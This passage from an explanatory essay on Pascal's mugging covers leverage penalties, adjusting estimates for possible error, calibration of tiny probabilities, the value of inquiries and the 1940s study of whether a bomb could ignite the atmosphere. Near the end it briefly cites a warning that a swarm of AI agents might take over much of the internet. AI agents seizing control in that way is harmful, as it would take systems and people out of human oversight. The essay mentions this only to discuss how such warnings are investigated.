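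*Pascal's Muggle* supports the penalty with a counting argument. Suppose that at most ten occasions decide any person's fate, and that at most ten people share responsibility for each occasion. Then at most 100 people decide any one person's fate, so a population of M people contains at most 100M pairs of a decider and a person affected. Anyone who decides the fate of N people is the decider in N of those pairs. So at most 100M/N people can have that much influence, and the chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most 100/N. Multiplying that chance by N lives gives an expected value of at most 100 lives before any evidence comes in, whatever number the mugger names.

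Hanson's argument concerns only how likely a given person is to be the one in control. The penalty doesn't treat a disaster as less likely just because it would be bad. Yudkowsky rejected that idea in the comments on his 2007 post, pointing out that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, rather than dismiss the possibility because it would kill so many people.

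This argument applies less neatly to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. Counting people gives no penalty here because he is the only person affected. *Pascal's Muggle* suggests that one can count causes and effects in general instead of people, so Pascal might count days. In a life of 10^18 days, very few can be days on which all the others depend, so a randomly chosen day is very unlikely to be the one in the alley.

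*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would make people absurdly pessimistic about ordinary large problems. If global warming will affect trillions of future people, humanity would have to start by assuming that it has perhaps one chance in trillions of doing anything about it. But this is only a prior, and 40 bits of evidence can overcome odds of a trillion to one. *Pascal's Muggle* considers a far larger case, in which the 10^11 humans who have ever lived are responsible for a future containing 10^80 centuries of life. Yudkowsky puts the prior for this at about one in 10^68, which takes about 226 bits to overcome. Human eyes send the brain about a megabit a second, so a look around the room provides enough evidence if only people on Earth have experiences like ours.

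The possibility of an infinite population, which the *Notes* also raise, is harder to answer. If there are infinitely many people, each could control N others without any two controlling the same person. The counting argument then no longer limits the share of people who can have such control. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite worlds and suspects that the problem is with infinity.

### When no evidence would be enough

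A penalty of one in 10^100 would still take only about 332 bits of evidence to overcome. If the mugger promises to save 10^(10^100) lives, overcoming the penalty would take more than 10^100 bits. *Pascal's Muggle* is named after a person in this position. The mugger tears open the sky and offers to rearrange the planets, and the muggle agrees that he must be a Matrix Lord but remains certain that he won't save that many people. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could never supply a likelihood ratio above 10^(10^26), and he thinks even this figure is absurdly generous. Long before the evidence became that strong, the muggle would find it more probable that her neurons had rearranged themselves at random to fake it. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, no possible experience could convince her.

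The same prior can also lead someone to reject a good physical theory. A few days later, a colleague shows the muggle some simple equations that account for dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support 10^(10^100) people. That would give people alive today enormous leverage, because they could prevent this future by destroying civilisation. The muggle therefore concludes that the equations must be wrong, despite the evidence for them. This is a more serious problem than her stubbornness in the alley, because nobody has made her a promise and the colleague has no interest in the number of descendants.

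Evidence can still change her *behaviour*. Suppose the torn sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion. Her probability for 3^^^3 lives rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3, which gives the offer an expected value of a billion lives, so she pays the five dollars. She would also pay for any other number of lives, since only the strength of the evidence affects the result. Yudkowsky finds this less foolish than ignoring the sky but still suspicious, because she pays while practically certain that it achieves nothing. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, which favours penalising very large stakes in the prior, also concedes that some long shots remain worth taking under the penalty.

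The first part of Yudkowsky's repair combines the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty. Under the leverage penalty alone, a mugger's offer to save 3^^^3 lives for five dollars could have a probability of exactly 1 in 3^^^3. Its expected value would then be one life, which many people would consider a bargain at that price. Adding up the expected values of such offers for every possible number of lives would also give an infinite total. If a scenario involves N lives and takes K bits to describe, the combined penalty gives it a probability of about (2^−K)/N, so it contributes only about 2^−K lives to the sum. These contributions add up to no more than 1, however many lives the scenarios involve.

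He also proposes that someone who sees strong evidence for a claim she had thought extremely unlikely should reconsider her prior. If she had put the odds at a quadrillion to one against and then saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion, a simple update would leave the odds at a million to one against. She should instead suspect that her first estimate was wrong, since a person with well-calibrated priors would almost never encounter such evidence. The muggle can therefore believe her colleague's equations.

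But the mugger can fairly reply that if a torn sky would lead her to take him seriously, and its likelihood ratio can't exceed 10^(10^26), then to be consistent she must already give his claim a probability of at least about 1 in 10^(10^26). Multiplied by 3^^^3 lives, that is more than enough to make her pay. Yudkowsky admits the inconsistency and defends it as a consequence of limited computing power. A mathematician might give a theorem a 50% chance, then raise it to 90% after seeing a lemma that makes it obvious, though the theorem followed from her axioms all along. He thinks a person has to see the evidence, not just imagine it. This is a reasonable description of how people discover mistakes, but it leaves open when a prior counts as mistaken and what should replace it, and Yudkowsky himself called the problem "wide-open".

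It is also unclear what kind of reality the combined penalty would describe. Yudkowsky's best guess is a multiverse in which each world has a fixed amount of reality, shared among its inhabitants, so that each person in a crowded world is less real. A commenter on the 2007 post had made a related suggestion about value, weighting each person so that the people in a world can never outweigh the world's own prior. Yudkowsky asked whether adding one very happy person to a universe of 100 extremely happy people would then make things worse, by taking a little weight from each of the 100. He saw no reason to accept that.

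### Rewards for refusing

The many-muggers reply, modelled on rival gods, doesn't require larger rewards to be less likely. One of the mugger's friends might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused to pay. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* argues that Pascal left such rewards out of his calculation only because nobody had mentioned them. If he can match them one to one with equal rewards for paying, he can ignore both sets.

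According to the paper, small probabilities do not cancel out whenever a known cause or a piece of evidence favours one side. For example, the chance that the mugger will knock Pascal out during any particular quadrillionth of a second is minute. Pascal still steps back, because doing so makes every one of these possibilities less likely and nothing comparable more likely. Similarly, the risk that a car journey worsens climate change is slight, but it is greater than the chance that the journey helps.

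Muggers can sometimes supply such evidence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines a mugger who has robbed you several times before with small threats and has always kept his word. Another replies that the mugger is much more likely to have developed a disease that makes him lie than to have acquired magical powers. That is probably true, but it doesn't make him equally likely to do the opposite of what he says. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that even if saving and killing 3^^^3 people were equally probable beforehand, hearing the mugger say "save" would almost certainly shift the odds by some minute amount, which is enough for the mugging to work when so many lives are at stake.

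Matching also becomes unreliable when each side has infinitely many possibilities. Two endless lists of equal rewards can be paired off exactly, or paired so that a thousand rewards are left over on one list. This matters because de Blanc's theorem implies that, under his assumptions, neither side has a total that could determine which pairing is right.

The many-muggers reply therefore needs a condition much like the one Pascal's first calculation needed. If paying changes his chance of receiving n days by d(n), the promise is worth n × d(n), and d(n) has to be zero or shrink at least as fast as n grows. The paper's Stranger thinks the mugger's words may not help his case, because a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet. If that makes d(n) slightly negative, Pascal should keep his wallet. But he would then be keeping it for vast rewards he will almost certainly never receive,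 and a mugger with a slightly better story could persuade him to hand it over.

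## How much should estimates be corrected for possible error?

Pascal has trusted his own numbers so far, but he could be wrong about them in two ways. He may be too confident that the mugger has no powers, and raising his probability to correct for this would strengthen the mugger's case. His estimate of the deal's value may also be far too high, as surprisingly large estimates often are, and lowering it would weaken that case.

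### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a safety report calculates that an experiment has one chance in a billion of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should not simply adopt this figure, because it is the probability of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

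P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, which is one in a billion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the overall probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds one in 10 million. The total is about a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

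A smaller probability in the report would barely change the reader's total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^-40 that black holes from a particle collider would cause a disaster. With that figure and the same two guesses about flaws, the reader's total would still be about 10^-7.

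Correcting for a possibly flawed argument tends to raise a very small estimate, even if the argument is just as likely to have overstated the risk as understated it. An estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, but it can rise by far more. For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters, since it might change 10% to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues break P(A) down into the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

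There are no good statistics on how often risk assessments fail, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. These figures make 1 in 1,000 a reasonable guess for an error in a simple calculation. They are a weaker guide to serious flaws, since most of the statistical errors came from rounding and copying, which would rarely overturn a conclusion.

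### The colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, critics feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. One influential analysis used the rates at which cosmic rays collide in space and stars explode to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported limit.

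The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's survival of natural collisions over billions of years, but everyone who considers this question lives on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues use the episode to show that experts can miss an important flaw. It also shows that P(X | not-A) can be small, since the repaired argument gave a smaller upper bound on the risk than the strangelet analysis had.

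People then worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create dangerous black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with three arguments. Well-supported theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created charged ones without harming the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still observe. A black hole could be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million, though arguments that share some physics are not fully independent.

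Ord and colleagues admired this work but thought it left a gap. They counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in return for running the collider, the probability of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. A safety argument can fail in many ways without the Earth being in any danger, as the strangelet case did, which is a good reason to expect the chance of disaster given a flaw to be small but doesn't show that it is below 0.15%.

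The collider has since run for years without harming the planet. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived a catastrophe to observe it.

### Is there a minimum probability for absurd claims?

The mugger could use the same formula. Pascal gave him one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, but Pascal's reasons for doubting him might be flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and that if there is one, the mugger has one chance in a billion of delivering. Pascal's probability then rises to about 10^-12, and the expected value of the promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days rises from 100 days to a million. If Pascal made the same correction whatever the mugger promised, p(n) would never fall below 10^-12, and the mugger could succeed against any victim by naming a large enough number.

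Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses cancel out. This answer works for pencils but, like the many-muggers reply, it works less well against the mugger, because he has supplied a mechanism, however implausible, that favours paying.

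A better answer is that the formula sets no minimum probability. P(X | not-A) is itself an estimate, and it can be as small as the evidence warrants. If Pascal's reasons for doubting the mugger were flawed, he would lose one argument against the mugger's powers without gaining any evidence for them.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticises how some donors reason about a charity's claim to save 10^50 lives. They don't feel confident enough to give the claim a probability below one in a million, so they use one in a million and conclude that a donation saves 10^44 lives on average. This takes them from confusion about the claim to near certainty that it should determine where their money goes.

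Never assigning a probability below one in a million also leads to contradictions. If 100 million people each claimed to be the *only* person with magic powers, they could not all have a one-in-a-million chance of being right, because the probabilities would add up to 100, more than the maximum of 1. This limits how many such claims can have that probability, but it doesn't determine which ones should have less, so a mugger with no rivals could still be given a one-in-a-million chance.

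Refusing a bet is also a poor guide to the probability a person assigns. Karnofsky would hesitate to bet at a million to one that no flying spaghetti monster is behind his head, because he could lose so much. But he would not take the other side at those odds, so his hesitation does not mean he gives the monster a one-in-a-million chance.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

Karnofsky had earlier proposed a correction to the value of an offer, in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He compares it to adjusting ratings for the number of reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three five-star reviews. The website BeerAdvocate allowed for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, three five-star reviews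 give a beer a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give it 4.70.

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics of doing the same for estimates of how much good an action does. Suppose that the values of actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth X, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of s. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of a true value v is proportional to

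exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(X − v)²/(2s²))

The prior supplies the left-hand factor and the estimate supplies the right-hand one. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where the slope of the exponent is zero:

−v + (X − v)/s² = 0, which gives v = X/(1 + s²)

In the mugger's case, Karnofsky assumes that the estimate, X, is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so he sets its error, s, equal to X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, 100 to about 0.01, and a million to about a millionth. Once the estimate exceeds 1, a larger promise makes the offer less attractive.

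GiveWell contrasts this with a common way of trying to be cautious, which is to assume that an estimate has a 99.99% chance of being completely wrong and multiply it by the remaining 0.01%. This also reduces an estimate of 100 to 0.01, but it reduces an estimate of a million only to 100, which is 100 million times Karnofsky's figure.

Karnofsky made the same complaint about *Probing the Improbable* in a discussion with Toby Ord below the post. That paper allows for a 90% chance that its method is wrong, and finds that the remaining 10% is still enough to raise a report's figure from 10^-9 to about 10^-7. He thinks allowances like this look conservative but aren't.

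### How much depends on thin tails

In Karnofsky's example, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 is only about 1.65 times as probable if the true value is 100 as if it is 0, but the bell-curve prior makes a true value of 100 about 10^2,171 times less probable than a true value of 0. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, the most detailed reply to Karnofsky, objects that he has in effect ruled out extraordinary values before looking at any evidence.

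The reply illustrates his reasoning with an imaginary invention called a metawidget. Before any analysis, it has a 50% chance of being worth 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worth nothing. The smaller payoff contributes 0.5 to the expected value and the larger one 0.01. An analysis then gives a value of 100. The analysis is right half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random, so this result is four times as likely if the metawidget is worth 100 as if it is worth 1. The larger payoff's contribution therefore quadruples relative to the smaller one's, but the smaller one still contributes more than twelve times as much.

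This supports Karnofsky, but the result changes if the spectacular outcome is worth 10,000 instead of 100 and has the same prior probability. It then contributes twice as much to expected value as the modest outcome before the analysis and eight times as much afterwards. Karnofsky's conclusion holds only if probabilities fall fast enough as values rise, which is what Pascal was trying to establish.

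A log-normal prior, in which the *logarithm* of value follows a bell curve, has much fatter tails. Suppose that a typical action is worth 1, that the standard deviation of value is one factor of ten, and that the standard deviation of the estimate's error is two factors of ten. The median of the adjusted value is then the fifth root of the estimate. An estimate of 100 shrinks to 2.5, and an estimate of 10^20 shrinks to 10,000. The mean, which is the expected value, is about eight times the median in both cases. The mugger can therefore overcome this correction by raising his promise, unless the error grows along with it.

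Ord agreed in the discussion that estimates should be adjusted towards a prior, but wrote that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution fits the mugger or the collider. Karnofsky thought these distributions were more reasonable for such cases than Ord did, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them. Ord seems right about the mugger. A bell curve of errors centred on 100 treats 0 and 200 as equally likely and allows large negative values, while the mugger will almost certainly deliver everything or nothing.

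A commenter on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues that anyone who takes a prior as extreme as 10^-50 at face value can't then dismiss equally extreme likelihood ratios as expert overconfidence.

According to the reply, adjusting an estimate for the rarity of extraordinary results is also a mistake if the person who made it has already allowed for that rarity, because the prior is then counted twice. The probability of one in 10 quadrillion given by Bostrom's Pascal was meant to reflect everything he knew about the world, including how seldom strangers in alleys have magic powers. If it did, the surplus of nearly 100 days already takes his experience into account. Raising his probability with Ord's formula could also correct for the same thing twice, since he may already have allowed for flaws in his reasoning.

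By 2014 Karnofsky had changed the presentation. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* he treats an explicit calculation as one of several models in a person's head, alongside rules of thumb such as "giving money to strangers is rarely a good idea", and gives less weight to more uncertain models. He wants to be someone who would gladly pay $1 for a *reliable* 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse a stranger in the street who claims to offer the same thing. His fat-tailed examples use medians because the means came out unrealistically high. This is a significant concession, because a median ignores any prize with less than a 50% chance, so if he relied on medians he would also refuse the reliable offer. He says the same qualitative points hold for means but has not worked out an example.

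### Planning for the next mugger

In Russell's dialogue, Arnauld advises Pascal to plan for his own mistakes about expected utilities. Even careful people have reason to expect such mistakes. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose ten deals are all worth nothing, and Pascal's estimates of them are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The deal he picks will have an estimated value of about 1.5 on average. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as a proposed solution to this problem, although Karnofsky did not mention the curse directly.

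Planning ahead makes it easier for someone to refuse an offer even when they can't find a flaw in it. Bostrom's Pascal gave up his wallet because he could find no flaw in the mugger's mathematics. If he had decided beforehand that most such offers rest on mistakes he wouldn't be able to spot, failing to spot one would have been almost no evidence that the offer was sound, and he would have had no reason to abandon his plan.

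But if Pascal corrects for error by a fixed factor, the mugger only has to promise more. Suppose Pascal decides that 999 out of 1,000 offers that look like bargains are worthless, and that the rest are worth what they seem. The promise of 10^18 days is now worth a tenth of a day, so he keeps his wallet, but a promise of 10^20 days is still worth ten days. Knowing that he makes mistakes does not by itself give him a reason to trust larger promises less.

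Uncertainty about a probability also does not always lower an expected value. If Pascal thinks the right figure is equally likely to be zero or two in 10 quadrillion, his average is still one in 10 quadrillion, and the deal's expected value is unchanged. To justify a lower estimate, he needs a reason to think that his errors make it too high on average.

### How well people judge small probabilities

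Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises earlier research in which people tended to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid estimates close to 0 or 1.

Betting markets offer a much larger test. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket, where people buy tokens that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 5 cents corresponds roughly to a 5% probability. Tokens that cost less than 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every market was weighted equally and 19.3% when every dollar was, though the second figure is too imprecise to rule out no loss. When related markets were grouped by event and every event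 was weighted equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%. A 6.3% loss on 5-cent tokens would mean that they paid out about 4.7% of the time, so buyers may overestimate long shots in this range, but not by much.

People can also underestimate probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, about threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. One such surprise among 38 questions would not be remarkable, but across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes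 an average probability of only 9.7%. These outcomes had a common cause, so they count as fewer than four independent failures. Accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to people's views about long-term risks.

Researchers disagree about whether skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to rare disasters. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends the superforecasting programme, concedes that it is unclear how much the programme's methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. It also asks how critics such as Nassim Taleb can justify extreme precautions without tacitly judging how likely such events are. In reply, *The Probability Conflation* (2023) points out that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable to the extreme events of 2008.

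Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a similar gap between ordinary and extreme outcomes in language models' forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly change course, as in epidemics. More capable models made worse forecasts of the full range of outcomes because they set the upper end too high. Scoring the same forecasts only on whether the quantity would pass a single conventional threshold made the more capable models look better.

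All of these tests concern probabilities far larger than Pascal's. If eight billion perfectly calibrated people each made one forecast a day at a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, they would wait about 3,400 years on average for one of the events to happen. So no track record can show that someone is good at judging such probabilities. Ord and colleagues note, following Yudkowsky, that people get some very small probabilities right, since otherwise nobody could run a lottery. But a lottery's organisers can count the tickets and inspect the machine that draws them, and Pascal has nothing comparable to check.

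## When is an unlikely hypothesis worth investigating?

Pascal may be able to check the claim itself, even though he can't check his probability against a track record. A claim can be worth looking into even if it is not worth acting on, as with the repairman's warning to Ana.

### What free information is worth

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Suppose a woman must choose one of several options and can first make an observation. For each possible result e, let P(e) be its probability and EU(A | e) the expected utility of option A given that result. If she chooses without looking, she has to pick one option for all the results, and the most she can expect is

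the largest value, over all options A, of Σ P(e) × EU(A | e)

If she looks first, she can pick a different option for each result, and she expects

Σ P(e) × (the largest value of EU(A | e) over all options A)

The second sum can't be smaller, because given any particular result, the best option is at least as good as the one she would have picked in advance. It is larger if some possible result would change her choice, and otherwise the observation is worth nothing to her.

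Others had made versions of Good's argument before him. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds one in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note.

The proof assumes that the woman maximises expected utility, updates on what she sees by Bayes' theorem, and still has the same options after looking. Looking must not use up anything she values, including time. It must also not change the facts her options depend on. A customs officer who telephones a smuggler to ask about his cargo violates this last condition, because the smuggler may respond by throwing it overboard. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion clearly false as Good stated it and examines the proof's assumptions.

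Good's theorem assumes that people become certain of what they learn, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to cases where they don't, such as when they glimpse a card in bad light. The assumption that beliefs are precise matters more for wildly unlikely claims. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible rules for choice, the theorem fails when a person's beliefs are imprecise. It therefore doesn't guarantee that looking at the evidence is worthwhile for someone who can say only that the chance the mugger is telling the truth lies between 10^-20 and 10^-12. It also doesn't guarantee this for an agent whose expected utilities are undefined, like the one in de Blanc's theorem.

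### The price of an inquiry

Investigating a hypothesis costs money, so we have to decide how much to spend. Suppose a company believes a new process has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 billion accident, which a $1 million precaution would prevent. The expected loss is only $10,000, so the precaution costs a hundred times what it is worth.

Now suppose that an inquiry would show for certain whether the accident is coming. If it is, the company spends $1 million and saves $10 billion. If it isn't, the company does what it would have done anyway. The inquiry is therefore worth

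10^-6 × ($10,000,000,000 − $1,000,000) = $9,999

The company should pay anything up to that amount, even though 999,999 times in a million it will learn only that it had nothing to fear. (This treats every dollar as equally valuable. A company that the accident would bankrupt might pay more.)

A cheaper precaution can make the inquiry less valuable. If the precaution cost $5,000, the company should simply buy it, and the inquiry could save at most that $5,000. In general, even a decisive inquiry is worth at most the expected loss or the price of the precaution, whichever is smaller.

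This limit applies to Bostrom's Pascal too. He would pay without any test, so a decisive test is worth at most the wallet, which he values at one happy day, and the mugger can't increase that by promising more. An imperfect test may be worth nothing. Suppose Pascal asks for a demonstration, which a fraud would always refuse and a genuine Operator would refuse one time in ten. A refusal lowers Pascal's probability that the mugger is genuine to a tenth of what it was, and the expected value of the deal from 100 days to ten. He would still pay, so by his own arithmetic he was right not to ask. With a large enough promise, the same would be true of any test that can leave some chance that the mugger is genuine.

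The company's inquiry can also be unreliable. Let p be the probability of the accident, L the loss and C the cost of the precaution. Suppose the inquiry detects a coming accident with probability s and raises a false alarm with probability f. If the company buys the precaution whenever the alarm sounds, the inquiry is worth

p × s × (L − C) − (1 − p) × f × C

If this is negative, the company should ignore the alarm, and the inquiry is worth zero.

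| Share of coming accidents detected | False alarms | Value of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | $9,999 |
| 50% | none | about $5,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | about $8,900 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | nothing |

When a danger is rare, an investigator who seldom raises false alarms is worth much more than one who never misses an accident. Missing half of all accidents only halves an inquiry's value, but a 1% rate of false alarms makes it worthless. The precaution is worth buying only if the probability of an accident is above 1 in 10,000, and an alarm from the last inquiry in the table raises that probability to only about 1 in 10,100.

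### Thousands of hypotheses

Now suppose that any of a thousand different chemical reactions could cause the accident, that all are equally likely, and that their combined probability is still one in a million. Each reaction then has a probability of one in a billion, and a decisive check of any one is worth about $10. A single test that covered all of them, such as running the process in a sealed chamber, would still be worth $9,999.

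If the worries are separate and each has a one-in-a-million chance, every decisive check is worth $9,999, but the company may not have enough engineers for all of them. It should then rank the inquiries by value per hour:

priority = (value of the inquiry) ÷ (hours it takes)

The company should rank inquiries by their value per hour, because moving an engineer from an inquiry worth $100 an hour to one worth $500 an hour gains $400 an hour. It should work down the list until it runs out of hours or the next inquiry is worth less than it costs. The rule is only approximate when the last inquiry doesn't fit into the time left, and it needs adjusting when one inquiry would make another unnecessary.

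A less frightening hypothesis can deserve to be checked first if its check is worth more per hour. A decisive check for the $10 billion accident might take 100 hours, which makes it worth about $100 an hour. The company may also see a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that would cost it $100,000, a loss that a $50,000 repair would prevent. A decisive check for the fault is worth only $500, but if it takes one hour, the company should do it first.

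### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, and Edward Teller asked whether it could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause another, the reaction could spread around the planet.

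J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train east to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton remembered Oppenheimer also asking about the hydrogen in the oceans. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to confirm that no runaway reaction would happen.

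Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, had worked through the problem. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that he thought Teller and Oppenheimer had soon agreed. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos to do a fuller calculation. The first bomb test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

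Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the case in a secret report the following year. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays, which escape easily because air is transparent to them. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. The reaction could sustain itself only if this ratio fell below 1. Where they lacked data, they chose the assumption that made a self-sustaining reaction seem more likely. For example, they estimated the chance of fusion from the full size of the nuclei, and they assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, although some of the possible reactions release less.

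Even on these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and that thin margin applies at a temperature of about 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around a bomb at about one million degrees. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would replace at most one part in 10^26 of the lost energy. According to the 1946 report, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius all at once, because the fragments from each fusion would otherwise leave the hot region before passing on their energy.

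Bethe had a second argument that did not depend on these calculations. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, which reach 20 million degrees at their centres. If these elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would burn far more fiercely. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because the temperatures inside stars were themselves theoretical estimates.

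Konopinski and his colleagues could not rule out that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and they called further work "highly desirable". Bethe thought existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins" but wanted a fresh calculation before any test of an improved design. Wiescher and Langanke recount that bombs became far more powerful, and that in the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Alexander Zucker, a physicist who helped make the measurements, remembered that nobody told him directly what they were for. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

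This story is often told with a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Other retellings say three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, odds of one in three million would mean about 770 expected deaths. But Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. The 1946 report gives a safety factor, the ratio of energy losses to gains, rather than a probability. As with the colliders, most of any remaining risk lay in the possibility that the calculation was wrong, which a safety factor can't measure.

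This inquiry belonged near the top under the ranking rule. Teller had proposed a definite mechanism, a few specialists could check it with pen and paper, and a bad result would have been a reason to abandon the test. Measuring the reactions before Trinity is a harder case, because it would have taken scarce wartime hours. Bethe thought the theory was reliable without measurements, since the energies involved were lower than those physicists normally studied and he expected surprises at higher energies.

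The question seems to have remained open in Germany. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that Werner Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler was not pleased by the thought that the planet might become a glowing star under his rule.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* uses the American inquiry as a model for judging warnings about artificial intelligence. Its examples include the concern of Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The article is right that being terrible doesn't make an outcome probable, but its title fits the history badly. When Bethe began his calculation, he had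 no extraordinary evidence that the air would burn, and he didn't need any. We need extraordinary evidence to believe such a claim, but a much weaker reason can be enough to investigate it, and the article itself accepts that these warnings deserve serious investigation.

### Singling out a suspect

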